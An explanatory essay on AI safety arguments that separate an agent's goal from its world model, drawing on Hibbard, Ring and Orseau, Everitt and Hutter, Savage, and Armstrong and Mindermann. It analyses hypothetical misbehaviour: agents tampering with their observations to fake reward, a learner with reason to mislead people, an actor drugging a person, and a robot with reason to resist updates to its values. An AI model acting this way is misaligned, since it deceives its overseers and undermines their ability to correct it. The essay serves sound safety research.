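# Separating an AI agent's goals from its world model in safety arguments

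## Goals, world models and the argument that treats them separately

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a household robot or a program that operates a web browser for its owner. People who ask whether an agent is safe often divide it into a goal and a world model, which is the agent's picture of the world. They examine the goal closely because they can write it down and read it, but they assume only that the world model is good enough. This vocabulary comes partly from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and partly from machine learning, where engineers build agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions and then plan with those predictions. Whether the division supports a conclusion about safety depends on what the two parts are and what information must pass between them.

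### World model, utility function, planner

A world model is the part of an agent that estimates the present state of the world from observations and predicts what each action would lead to. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, talking to James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), summarized this as "state, action, next state". Perception is also part of the world model, because no agent receives the state of the world directly. A robot, for example, has to infer from camera images that there is a cup behind the kettle.

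*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes this as a loop. The world is in a hidden state s. The agent takes an action a, the state changes to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the new state produces an observation that shows only part of it. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each state the world might be in, and the agent revises it with every observation.

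Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its generated images look, while someone in reinforcement learning (training by reward) judges it by whether the agent does its task better. For a safety argument, the model has to predict the consequences of actions correctly, and the quality of its images matters little. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes a world model from a perfect simulator and from a complete ontology of reality. An ontology is the set of things and states a model uses to describe the world, and a learned one can easily include cups but not promises.

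The goal is whatever the agent's choices should bring about. Decision theorists write it as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. The number need not measure the agent's own comfort or profit. A utility function can just as well score outcomes by how they suit somebody else. Put together with the world model's probabilities, it yields the expected-utility rule: choose the action a that maximises

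EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, and U(o) is its utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works the rule through for a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5. Without it the walker ends up wet (0) or dry and unencumbered (10). So:

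- taking the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leaving it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The walker takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the chance falls to 0.4 and the utilities stay the same, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 6, more than taking it, so the walker leaves it. The choice also changes if the chance stays at 0.6 but the utilities change, as they do in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for unencumbered. The three outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4. Predicting what the walker will do therefore requires both the utilities and the forecast.

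The planner searches over actions and picks the one with the highest expected utility according to the world model. It sends queries, such as what follows from one step or from ten steps in a row, and the world model returns predictions. Chu and colleagues call the world model descriptive and the planner normative. They want people to distinguish the two because a bad result can come either from wrong predictions or from a wrong objective or poor search, and the repair differs.

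The rule of maximising over actions already contains an idealisation. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, it treats outcomes as a function of what the agent does, as if the agent stood outside its environment like someone playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. This rarely matters for a robot fetching tea, but it matters more for an agent that can alter its own workings or that shares the world with copies of itself.

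### A robot in Ada's house

Suppose a care robot works in Ada's home. Ada is sitting with a visitor, Ben. A dressmaker's mannequin stands in the corner, and a film is playing on the television. The robot's goal is to satisfy Ada's preferences. This is a preference-based goal because the designers name the person the robot should serve, called its principal, and the robot must find out what she wants.

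Its world model is a large neural network that takes in camera images and sound and attaches a label to each thing in the room. It correctly identifies Ada, Ben, the mannequin and the television, and it correctly treats the faces on the screen as pictures.

Ada says she is cold. Ben, her guest, is warm and wants the window left open, and a character in the film shouts at somebody to turn the heating off. The robot can close the window or leave it open. Its world model predicts that closing the window will probably leave Ada comfortable and that leaving it open probably will not. The utility function scores the outcomes by how well they suit Ada. The planner compares the two expected utilities, and the robot closes the window. The utility function gives no weight to the character's line, and it gives weight to Ben's wishes only to the extent that Ada cares about him.

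### The argument in four premises

Someone could try to show that this robot is safe by testing it in many rooms. They could instead make a factored safety argument, which reaches a conclusion about the whole agent from separate premises about its goal, its world model and its planner.

1. The goal is acceptable.
2. The world model is accurate enough.
3. The planner pursues that goal and no other.
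4. The terms of the goal refer, inside the model, to what people meant by them.

Therefore the agent's behaviour is acceptable.

The premise about the goal is almost easy to establish in Ada's house, though Ben might fairly ask why his comfort counts only through hers. In general, it is hard to establish. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a basic difficulty of the field: what people specify tends to differ from what they intend. Still, a critic can read a written goal and object to it.

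Whether a world model is accurate enough depends on the goal it serves. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the risks, argues that safety does not reduce to prediction error, and that a model has to be faithful enough for the decisions people or machines make with it. In the umbrella example, suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6 and the model puts it at 0.7. With the original utilities, the error is harmless because taking the umbrella is best at either probability. With the altered utilities, the error changes the decision. At 0.7, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, against 3.8 for leaving it at home, but at 0.6 leaving it is better. So nobody can certify a model as accurate enough and pick the goal afterwards. The argument states its premises separately, but the evidence for the accuracy premise has to take account of the goal.

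The premise about the planner assumes that it has no goal besides the one it was given. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world, needs money to do it, and sets up a sub-agent that cares only about making money. The sub-agent may then propose plans that make money and wreck the world. They add that a powerful enough search can produce such subsystems without anyone having asked for them. Someone who inspected only the top-level goal would not discover the subsystem's different goal.

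The remaining assumption is about reference. The word "Ada" in the goal has to pick out Ada in the world model. This is an interface assumption, a premise about what the world model must supply to the goal. People leave it out more easily than the others because it belongs to neither the goal nor the world model. Hibbard (2011) made an early version of this point in *Model-based Utility Functions*. When an agent learns its model, the designer can write the goal only as a specification for something in that model to match, and perhaps nothing will match it. If the robot's model had labelled the mannequin as Ada, the goal would still have made sense as written.

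Published safety proposals come close to this argument. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs with a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that certifies that the AI system meets the specification. They say the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model", and they require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification. The verifier therefore replaces the premise about the planner, but accuracy and reference must still be established by other means.

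LeCun (2023) makes the argument much more briefly, in slides for a talk at MIT. His proposed agent has a world model, a task objective that measures distance from the goal, and a guardrail objective made of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The agent looks for the sequence of actions that scores best on both objectives. But the guardrail scores predicted states, so it can penalise an injury to Ada only if the world model predicts the injury and can represent it as one. Making the terms immutable doesn't help meet either condition. LeCun goes straight from the goal to safety, leaving half the premises of the factored argument unstated.

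### Why people find it attractive

The goal is much smaller than the world model. "Serve Ada's preferences" is three words, and even a careful version with exceptions for emergencies and guests might fit on a few pages. The world model that goes with it may have billions of learned parameters, which nobody can read like a written document. The argument therefore treats the world model as a black box, which means that people can observe its inputs and outputs, but the argument does not rely on its internal workings.

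Treating the whole agent as a black box is far worse. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs an agent that reads a window of L symbols from an alphabet of B + 1 symbols. It proves that a checker that can only run the agent must observe at least (B + 1)^L + L − 1 different contexts before it can tell the safe version from the unsafe one. With two symbols and a window of twenty, that is 1,048,595 contexts, and real language models have windows of many thousands of symbols. This is a worst case, because the agent in the proof is designed to go through every possible context. But ordinary testing also has a poor record. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of release.

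A short, legible goal is very appealing because it offers safety through the way the agent is built. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun asks for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasts them with language models, whose makers rely on fine-tuning, a further round of training, for control and safety. The goal might also need approval only once, since engineers could replace the robot's world model with a better one and keep the approved goal. That hope is reasonable for the goal's wording, but somebody would still have to check that "Ada" refers to Ada in the new model.

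A better world model does not by itself make an agent safe. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's warning that agents which cannot predict the consequences of their actions might be dangerous. But accurate prediction helps an agent pursue whatever goal it has, including a bad one.

### Two claims that people confuse with it

The orthogonality thesis separates goals from intelligence, and it is often confused with the separation of goals from world models. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) formulates it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This claim is about which agents are possible, so it implies nothing about the robot in Ada's house. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a very intelligent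 system a goal of one's choosing. Somebody could accept the thesis and reject every factored safety argument. A person who denies it, perhaps believing that all very intelligent agents end up with similar goals, could still think the argument sound for a modest care robot.

Bostrom comes nearer to the factored argument in the same paper, under the heading of predictability through design competence. He reasons that if designers can engineer an agent to stably pursue a particular goal, then one can predict that it will pursue that goal. Nearly all the difficulty lies in engineering such an agent.

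*Orthogonality is expensive* (Beren, 2023) conflates these ideas. It states the orthogonality thesis as the view that goals and core intelligence separate cleanly, so that engineers could swap the world model, planner and reward function at will, and then objects that many trained systems are not like this. This is a good objection to the idea of swappable parts. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns directly which actions earn reward, without a planner consulting a model, and what it learned under one reward may be useless under another. Engineers accept this because full planning at every step takes far too much computation. The objection does not affect Bostrom's claim about possible agents, but it is a problem for the factored argument, which needs a goal that somebody can find and inspect.

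The argument requires an agent's goals and world model to have distinct roles, but they need not be separate modules in its software. Chu and colleagues observe that engineers commonly train the predictive part and the action-choosing part together, and that one can still tell which does what. Some designers build the parts separately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system named Scientist AI that estimates probabilities in answer to questions and has no goals of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an outer program receives the goal, makes the plan and queries the predictor about consequences. Building the parts separately does not guarantee that the predictor will never act like an agent, and the 2025 proposal discusses how it might come to do so despite its design.

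Separate modules can also be incompatible. Beren notes that when engineers train a system end to end on a single reward, its world model keeps only what was useful for that reward. For example, a model trained for vacuuming distinguishes floor from furniture and moving obstacles from fixed ones. If engineers installed it in the care robot beside a new file containing the goal "serve Ada", the goal and the world model would be separate, but the robot couldn't tell whom to serve because the model would represent both Ada and Ben only as moving obstacles.

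## Utility functions defined over a learned world model

An agent can be designed to keep its goal separate from its world model. The agent first learns the model, then scores the model's states with a utility function that represents its goal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked out the clearest version of this design to solve a problem with agents that can deceive themselves.

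### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) imagines an agent that can change its observations before it receives them, using a device called a delusion box. The world produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). At the start d changes nothing, but the agent controls d because each of its actions includes both something to do in the world and a program for the box to run. A household robot would have a delusion box if it could edit its camera feed or hold a photograph in front of its lens.

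A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is simply that reward. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is then worth more than P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

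P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent switches to the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.8, the agent needs to be about 83% sure. It can reach either level of confidence by experimenting with the box.

Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not full proofs. They reach the same conclusion about an agent whose goal is to see a certain sequence of observations, since the box can produce that sequence. They also reach it about an agent that scores by predicting its next observation, since the box can produce monotonous observations. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which prefers to look at the world because it wrote the box's program and so learns little from the output. Hibbard replies that this is a very specialised goal, while designers want to give agents many different ones.

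The self-deception is possible when the utility function takes only observations as input. Two histories with the same observations then get the same score, even if Ada is comfortable in one and freezing in the other. The agent may know that it faked the camera feed, but that knowledge does not affect the score, because the faking was an action and the function ignores actions.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report that Everitt and Hutter published in 2018 and replaced the next year, describes an agent that does its own scoring. It simulates possible futures and scores each one with its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by tampering with the reward signal or with its later reward functions, but it can still gain by corrupting the observations that the reward function evaluates. One of the report's examples is a surveillance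 agent that earns reward for less crime and short-circuits its cameras so that it sees none.

### Utility from the states of the model

Hibbard's proposal is to compute utility from what the agent believes about the world. The agent starts with its interaction history, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), which lists every action a and every observation o up to the present step t. A candidate model q is a program that takes in actions and produces observations, partly at random. The agent adopts the program that best explains the history:

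λ(h) = argmax over q of P(h | q) × ρ(q).

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the actions in h. The prior ρ(q) is the agent's belief in q before it has observed anything. Hibbard sets this prior to 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves it. "Argmax" means the q for which the product P(h | q)ρ(q) is largest, and λ(h) is that program.

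Suppose q produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, and the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. Then P(h | q) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that lists "1, 0, 1" would have P(h | q) = 1, but the list gets longer as the history grows, which lowers the program's prior.

Call the winning program q₀. While it runs, it passes through internal states, and these can represent things that no sensor reports, such as whether Ada is cold. Let z be a history of internal states. Several such histories may fit the same observations, so the agent weighs them by probability:

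u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u_q₀(h, z).

The sum runs over all internal histories z. P(z | h, q₀) is the probability that q₀ went through z, given the actions and observations in h. u_q₀(h, z) is the utility of h and z together, a number between 0 and 1. The planner picks actions that lead to histories with high u(h), as in the expected-utility rule.

The designer's specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", becomes the utility function u_q₀ only after a procedure matches it to something in the learned model q₀. Hibbard assumes that such a procedure exists but does not supply one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) makes the dependence on the model explicit by writing the utility function as a procedure applied to the learned model. Anyone who inspects the goal before the agent starts learning is therefore inspecting the procedure, because the utility function does not exist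 yet.

How much the designer can specify in advance depends on what people know about the environment. In chess they know everything, so they can write both the model and the utility function by hand. If they know nothing, they cannot write a model-based utility function. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes. An agent in it would begin with a training goal that makes it explore, then switch to its real goal once its model predicts well.

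### An agent that gains nothing by blinding itself

Hibbard tests the idea in two toy worlds. The simpler one amounts to a lamp that is either on or off. A fair coin toss sets the lamp's state every fourth step, and the state doesn't change between tosses. At each step the agent looks at the lamp and predicts its state at the next step. The utility is 1 if the prediction matches the lamp's actual state and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can also blind itself by replacing its view of the lamp with any image it chooses.

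Suppose the agent has just seen the toss turn the lamp on. According to q₀, the lamp will be on at the next step with probability 1, so a bet on "on" is worth 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The following two bets are also worth 1. The fourth bet is on a new toss and is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If the agent blinds itself permanently, it never learns how a toss came out, so every bet is worth 0.5. A picture of a lit lamp doesn't help, because q₀ correctly predicts that the picture depends on the agent's choice and carries no information about the lamp.

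If the utility function instead compares the bet with the agent's observation, the agent can bet "on", show itself a picture of a lit lamp and score 1 at every step, which beats the 0.875 it would get by watching. The world, the learning method and the planner are the same in both cases. The only difference is whether the utility function is defined over the picture or over the lamp as the model represents it.

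In the other toy world, the utility depends on a variable that no sensor reports, so the agent has to infer it from two variables it can see. The hidden sequence slips with probability 0.01 at each step, so the agent's estimate gets worse if it stops watching. Hibbard proves that this particular agent will not blind itself. He acknowledges that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

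The same reasoning applies to goals that aren't bets. Suppose the robot's model gives a probability of 0.7 that Ada is comfortable and 0.3 that she is cold. Looking at her doesn't by itself change the expected utility, which stays at 0.7. But if the robot looks and finds her cold, it can close the window. Suppose this makes her comfortable with probability 0.9. The expected utility of looking first is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Closing the window without looking would be a poor choice if it made her too hot whenever she was already comfortable. Covering the lens with a photograph of a contented Ada leaves the expected utility at 0.7.

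Hibbard cautions that in a deterministic environment, where nothing happens by chance, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so its utility function places no extra value on observation. In the lamp world, for example, the agent could close its eyes between tosses without losing any utility. In the 2015 book, Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally random and no agent can predict it perfectly. This guarantees some incentive to keep observing, but the incentive could be very small. An agent that was nearly certain about everything relevant to its goal might stop watching to save a little electricity.

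A more serious limit is that the utility function is computed from the lamp in q₀, not from the lamp itself. If q₀ treated a photograph of Ada as Ada, the robot could raise its utility with a photograph. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the method requires an accurate model, and says that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The protection against self-deception therefore depends on both the goal and the model, because the robot needs the model to predict which of its own actions would spoil its view.

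### A learner that never acts

An agent that pursues a goal while it is still learning can do damage before its model is accurate. Giving it human values is also circular, because learning what people value takes a powerful AI system, but a powerful system is safe only if it already knows what people value. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes to break this circularity with two agents. The first learns the model and never acts, and the second then pursues a utility function computed from that model.

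The learner still needs to know what actions lead to, so its history must include actions. Hibbard has other agents, which he calls surrogates, supply them by talking with people while the learner watches. He assumes that the surrogates are safe, about as capable as humans, and independent of the learner and of one another. In the 2015 version, each surrogate talks with only one person, so that none of them builds up a model of society. After a period the designers have fixed, the learner reports its model. Assuming a supply of safe human-level agents is a smaller assumption than assuming a safe superhuman one, but it would need a separate argument.

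Hibbard's Proposition 2 claims that the learner will report its model accurately and will take no unintended instrumental actions. An instrumental action is something an agent does because it helps with its goal, such as seizing more computers. Write h₀ for the history that the learner has watched. The proof then rests on four premises:

1. The learner consists of the formula for λ(h₀) and nothing else. It has no rule for choosing actions in the world, and it makes no predictions about the future.
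2. One can still read the formula as a goal, which is to make P(h₀ | q) × ρ(q) as large as possible, with a single action, which is to report the best q.
3. This quantity depends only on h₀ and q.
4. The history h₀ is complete before the learner computes and reports anything, so the report cannot change it.

The learner therefore cannot improve its score by reporting a different program. It makes no predictions, so it cannot choose a report for its consequences, even though the history may well contain enough evidence to work out what people will do with the report.

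The result rules out a real danger, though Hibbard grants that it may seem obvious. A learner that maximised the sum of its scores over many future rounds would have a reason to mislead people, because a misleading report that made them easier to predict would raise its later scores. Hibbard's learner lacks this reason because it maximises a single quantity over a finished history. If people run it again next year, the new history will contain the effects of the old report, but the new computation will again treat its history as fixed.

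In the proposition, "accurately" means only that the learner reports the most probable program given what it has seen. That program can be wrong if the history was short or unusual, so the proposition doesn't establish the accuracy premise of the factored argument. It also doesn't show that the model is safe to use, because a program that describes the world will contain simulated people and perhaps other agents that a planner has to deal with.

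### What the proof leaves open for a trained learner

The learner in the proof can't be built in practice. Hibbard shows that a computer could find λ(h₀) in finite time. A program that just lists the history has some length n, and any longer program must score worse, so the computer only has to try programs up to length n. If n is 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ of them. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, describes the design as finitely but not practically computable.

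In practice, engineers would train a neural network to predict the history and stop when it predicted well enough. The premise that the learner is only the formula would then be false. Training selects a network for its score on the data, and many different networks can score well. One of them might contain a subsystem with its own goal, of the kind Demski and Garrabrant warn about. That network could predict the recorded history very well and still give a distorted account of a situation the history never covered. Proposition 2 doesn't show whether this is likely, because its proof concerns the exact maximiser.

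Everitt and Hutter similarly advise care in applying their theorems about idealised agents to practical systems, because neural networks do not update their beliefs perfectly. They also discuss an idealised agent that, by definition, considers only plans that use its original sensors and controls, but they leave open how to ensure this in a real agent. The learner's inability to act is likewise part of the definition in the proof, but engineers would have to enforce it in a data centre.

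### Modelled people who rate the future

The actor gets its utility function from the simulated answers of people in the model. It simulates asking each person d on a list compiled by the designers to rate a possible future between 0 and 1, and it averages the answers that are probable under the model. Hibbard prefers this to a written list of values because psychologists have found that people describe their own values inaccurately. A modelled person can also judge many specific futures that the real person would never think to mention.

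Let z′ be an internal history of the model that runs into the future, and let h_d(z′) be what person d experiences in it. If the person living in that future rates it, which Hibbard writes as u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)), the actor can raise its utility by changing the person. Suppose closing the window leads to a future that Ada, living in it, would rate at 0.8. The actor instead puts a drug in her tea that makes her content with anything, because she would rate the resulting future at 1.

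Hibbard fixes this by using the person's present values. He replaces the rating with u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′)), where z₀ is an internal history that ends at the present. The actor runs two copies of the model, one at the present and one in the future, and lets the present Ada explore the future copy through an interactive display before she rates it. She might give the closed window 0.8 and the drugged version of herself 0.1. The actor now closes the window, because nothing it does to Ada later can change the rating she gives today.

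The fix protects Ada's values only as far as she wants them protected. If the present Ada would approve of a future in which somebody had altered her values, the actor has no reason to avoid altering them. In 2019 Hibbard called it an interesting question how people would rate such futures. He had already listed other weaknesses in the original paper, including that the modelled Ada looks at a future without living in it, and that human values don't satisfy the conditions for a utility function. Accuracy is also a difficulty, because the model has to predict Ada's reactions to scenes that no real person has witnessed, and the learner's history contains little evidence about those.

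Hibbard combines many people's ratings by applying a function to each one that rises more steeply at low values, then averaging the results. With a square root, for example, raising a person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13 to their term in the average, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.05. The actor therefore does more for people who are badly off. Hibbard later called this a hack that he used because he lacked a good theoretical answer.

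He writes, "I cannot offer a proof that πm avoids all unintended behaviors," where πm is the actor. But he argues that it will not cause human extinction, since every sane person would rate extinction close to 0 and the actor looks for futures with high ratings. That doesn't follow, even if the model is accurate, because ratings only range from 0 to 1 and a slightly higher rating can outweigh a small chance of extinction. Ignoring the curve, suppose a cautious plan is certain to lead to a future that everybody rates 0.7. A risky plan leads to a future that everybody rates 0.72 with probability 0.99, and kills everybody with probability 0.01. The risky plan has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.72 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 0.713, so the actor prefers it.

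### When the model changes, so does the goal

Hibbard has the actor compute a new model periodically, perhaps at every step. He asks whether it should also relearn people's values and redefine its utility function. Otherwise it will keep serving the values people held when it started, but redefining the function will change its goal over time, which he concedes could be risky.

In an earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proves that an agent will not choose to change its own utility function, provided that it discounts the future at a constant rate, that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and that it makes only changes that are strict improvements. The agent judges each change by its present utility function, and by that standard it gains nothing from adopting a different one. The proof doesn't cover the actor, because the actor does not choose its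 updates. They happen automatically, whether or not the present utility function favours them.

By 2015 Hibbard had decided that outdated values were the greater risk, and he asked whether anyone would want the prejudices of past centuries to run the world today. He also described a conflict that updates create. Suppose Ada now loves quiet evenings, and the robot predicts that she will join a choir and come to find them dull. After the next update it would stop arranging quiet evenings. The robot judges outcomes by its present utility function, which keeps it from drugging Ada. But that function also counts the missing evenings as a loss, so the robot has a reason to prevent the update and hold on to the values she has today.

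Whether the robot acts on that reason depends on how it plans. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two kinds of planner. One foresees how a changed goal would change its later actions, so it tries to protect its present goal. The other assumes it will always follow today's plan, so it has no incentive to resist a correction, but also none to stop a hacker from rewriting its goal. The planning formula in Hibbard's paper is of the second kind, because it values each action as if the present utility function will guide every later choice. An actor that followed the formula exactly would accept its updates. The conflict arises once the actor also models its own updating, as a capable real-world agent might well do. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to make a practical agent plan reliably in either way.

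## Dividing an existing agent into a goal and a world model

Hibbard designed his agents in separate parts. Engineers usually train an agent as a whole, so making a factored safety argument about it requires dividing it afterwards. An observer can treat the agent as a black box and infer a goal and a world model from its choices, or can search its internals for parts that serve as each.

### Beliefs and utilities that trade off

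Suppose an observer watches the care robot decide about the window. Ada is either cold or warm, and the robot isn't sure which. The observer proposes that the robot gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and has these utilities:

- closing the window: 8 if Ada is cold, 4 if she is warm
- leaving it open: 0 if Ada is cold, 10 if she is warm

Closing the window is then worth 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 4 = 6, and leaving it open is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 10 = 5. The robot closes the window, so the proposal fits this behavior.

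A colleague thinks the robot believes with probability 2/3 that Ada is cold. She also thinks its utilities are the observer's multiplied by 3/4 when Ada is cold and by 3/2 when Ada is warm. Closing the window is then worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 6 = 6, and leaving it open is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 15 = 5.

The totals agree because 2/3 × 3/4 and 1/3 × 3/2 both equal 1/2. They would agree for any other action too, so no choice the robot makes can settle the dispute. Whenever utility may depend on the state, we can replace the probability p(s) of each state s with some other positive probability q(s) and multiply every utility in that state by p(s)/q(s). The expected utility of every action stays the same, so we can infer only the product of probability and utility from an agent's choices.

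Watching the robot learn doesn't help either. Suppose a thermometer gives a reading that is twice as likely if Ada is cold as if she is warm. The probability that she is cold rises from 1/2 to 2/3 on the observer's account, and from 2/3 to 4/5 on the colleague's. Closing the window is now worth 6.67 and the other action 3.33 on the observer's account, compared with 6 and 3 on the colleague's. Both of her values are 0.9 times his, so closing the window is still worth twice as much as the other action on either account.

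The dispute matters once engineers change the robot's world model. Suppose Ada is cold half the time, and the colleague is right that the robot has a wrong belief and odd utilities that happen to compensate for it. Engineers now install a better world model, which gives the correct probability of 1/2, and keep the goal. Closing the window is still worth 6, but leaving it open is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 15 = 7.5, so the robot starts leaving it open. This is a problem for engineers who hope to approve a goal once and then upgrade the world model.

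The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both a probability and a utility function from an agent's choices. People credit his third postulate, P3, often called state independence, with excluding the colleague's kind of account. It requires an agent that prefers one outcome to another to keep that preference in every state it considers possible. This excludes an agent that prefers serving tea when Ada is cold and serving coffee when she is warm.

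P3 isn't enough to make the probability unique. Multiplying utilities by 3/4 or 3/2 never reverses a ranking, and any two accounts that predict the same choices must satisfy the same axioms about choices. The probability becomes unique only because Savage's theorem also requires each outcome to have the same utility in every state. Suppose a cup of tea is worth 4 in both states on the observer's account, and therefore 3 in one state and 6 in the other on the colleague's. Someone offers the robot a choice between a bet that pays one cup if Ada is cold and a bet that pays one cup if she is warm. Both accounts value both bets at 2. Assuming that tea is worth the same in both states leads to the conclusion that the robot's probability is 1/2, but nothing in its behaviour supports that assumption over the alternative.

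The problem doesn't arise when the probabilities are known from the start. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, states von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences among lotteries with given probabilities. If those preferences satisfy four axioms, they determine the utility function up to the choice of zero point and unit.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) observe in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Such an agent has not had to learn how its environment works, so the fitted model describes its choices but is not guaranteed to predict anything correctly.

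### One policy, many planners and rewards

So far we have assumed the observer knows that the robot maximises expected utility. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They wrote about humans, who make mistakes, but their result applies to any agent.

They start from a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. They then look for a reward function R, which scores actions in situations, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits if p(R) = π. Their planner includes the agent's beliefs and biases, so it covers both the planner and the world model of the factored argument.

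Whatever the policy is, at least these pairs fit it:

- a perfect maximiser, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for doing anything else
- a perfect minimiser, with a reward of −1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for doing anything else
- an indifferent planner, which outputs π whatever the reward function is

When the robot closes the window, it may be trying to make Ada comfortable and planning sensibly. It may also have a goal of closing windows exactly when it does. Or it may hate closing windows but plan so badly that it always does what it least wants, or it may have a reflex that no goal influences. Any pair of reward and planner that fits the robot's behavior can also be turned into another that fits equally well, by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back before it starts. Changing the first explanation this way gives a robot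 that wants Ada to be miserable and fails every time.

A scientist would normally respond by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, much as Hibbard does for world models. The proof that this fails is short:

1. Anyone who has a program for a fitting pair can run the planner on the reward function and obtain π. So the program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
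2. Anyone who has a program for π can turn it into any of the three listed pairs by adding a few lines.
3. The three pairs are therefore about as short as any fitting pair can be.
4. Flipping the signs also takes only a few lines, so a pair and its mirror image have nearly the same length.

Suppose the shortest program for the robot's behaviour is a million bits long, and the extra lines add 500 bits. The pair with the window-closing goal then needs at most 1,000,500 bits, and no pair can be much shorter than a million. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the window-closing pair, because it has to contain everything in the policy and also separate the agent's goals from its mistakes.

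People infer one another's goals, and are mostly right. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about human nature, for instance that somebody who winces dislikes what has just happened, which cannot be derived from behaviour alone. The result then looks less alarming, because a few weak assumptions may rule out many wrong interpretations. Assuming that the agent is usually better than chance at getting what it wants rules out the perfect minimiser and the reflex, but not the maximiser that wants to do exactly what it does. The observer could exclude that maximiser by allowing only rewards that depend on the state of the room and not on the robot's actions. But that assumption would be wrong for a robot that has a goal about its own conduct, such as never lying to Ada.

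Someone could also write the programs in a language where the sensible explanation is short. The theorem allows this, since what counts as "a few lines" depends on the language. The assumption about what agents want would then be in the choice of language, where it is harder to notice and criticise.

More testing resolves a different ambiguity, namely which policy the agent has learned. Levine describes a game in which an agent collects a coin that sits at the right-hand end of the course during training. Two policies, moving right and going to the coin, fit the training data perfectly, and moving the coin distinguishes them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including those with the coin somewhere else, and many combinations of planner and reward still fit that behavior.

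Their theorem is about policies, so it doesn't rule out learning more by looking inside the agent. *AGI safety from first principles* recommends looking inside for a related reason. Practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying only that an agent maximises one predicts very little. The essay argues that people will need to examine how an agent thinks to find its goals if it plans imperfectly.

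### Recovering a world model from a policy

An observer who knows the goal can do much better. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains an accurate world model if the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current one completely.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that don't change over time.
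- The agent has at least two actions and can get from every state to every other.
- The agent takes a goal as an input and follows a deterministic policy for it.
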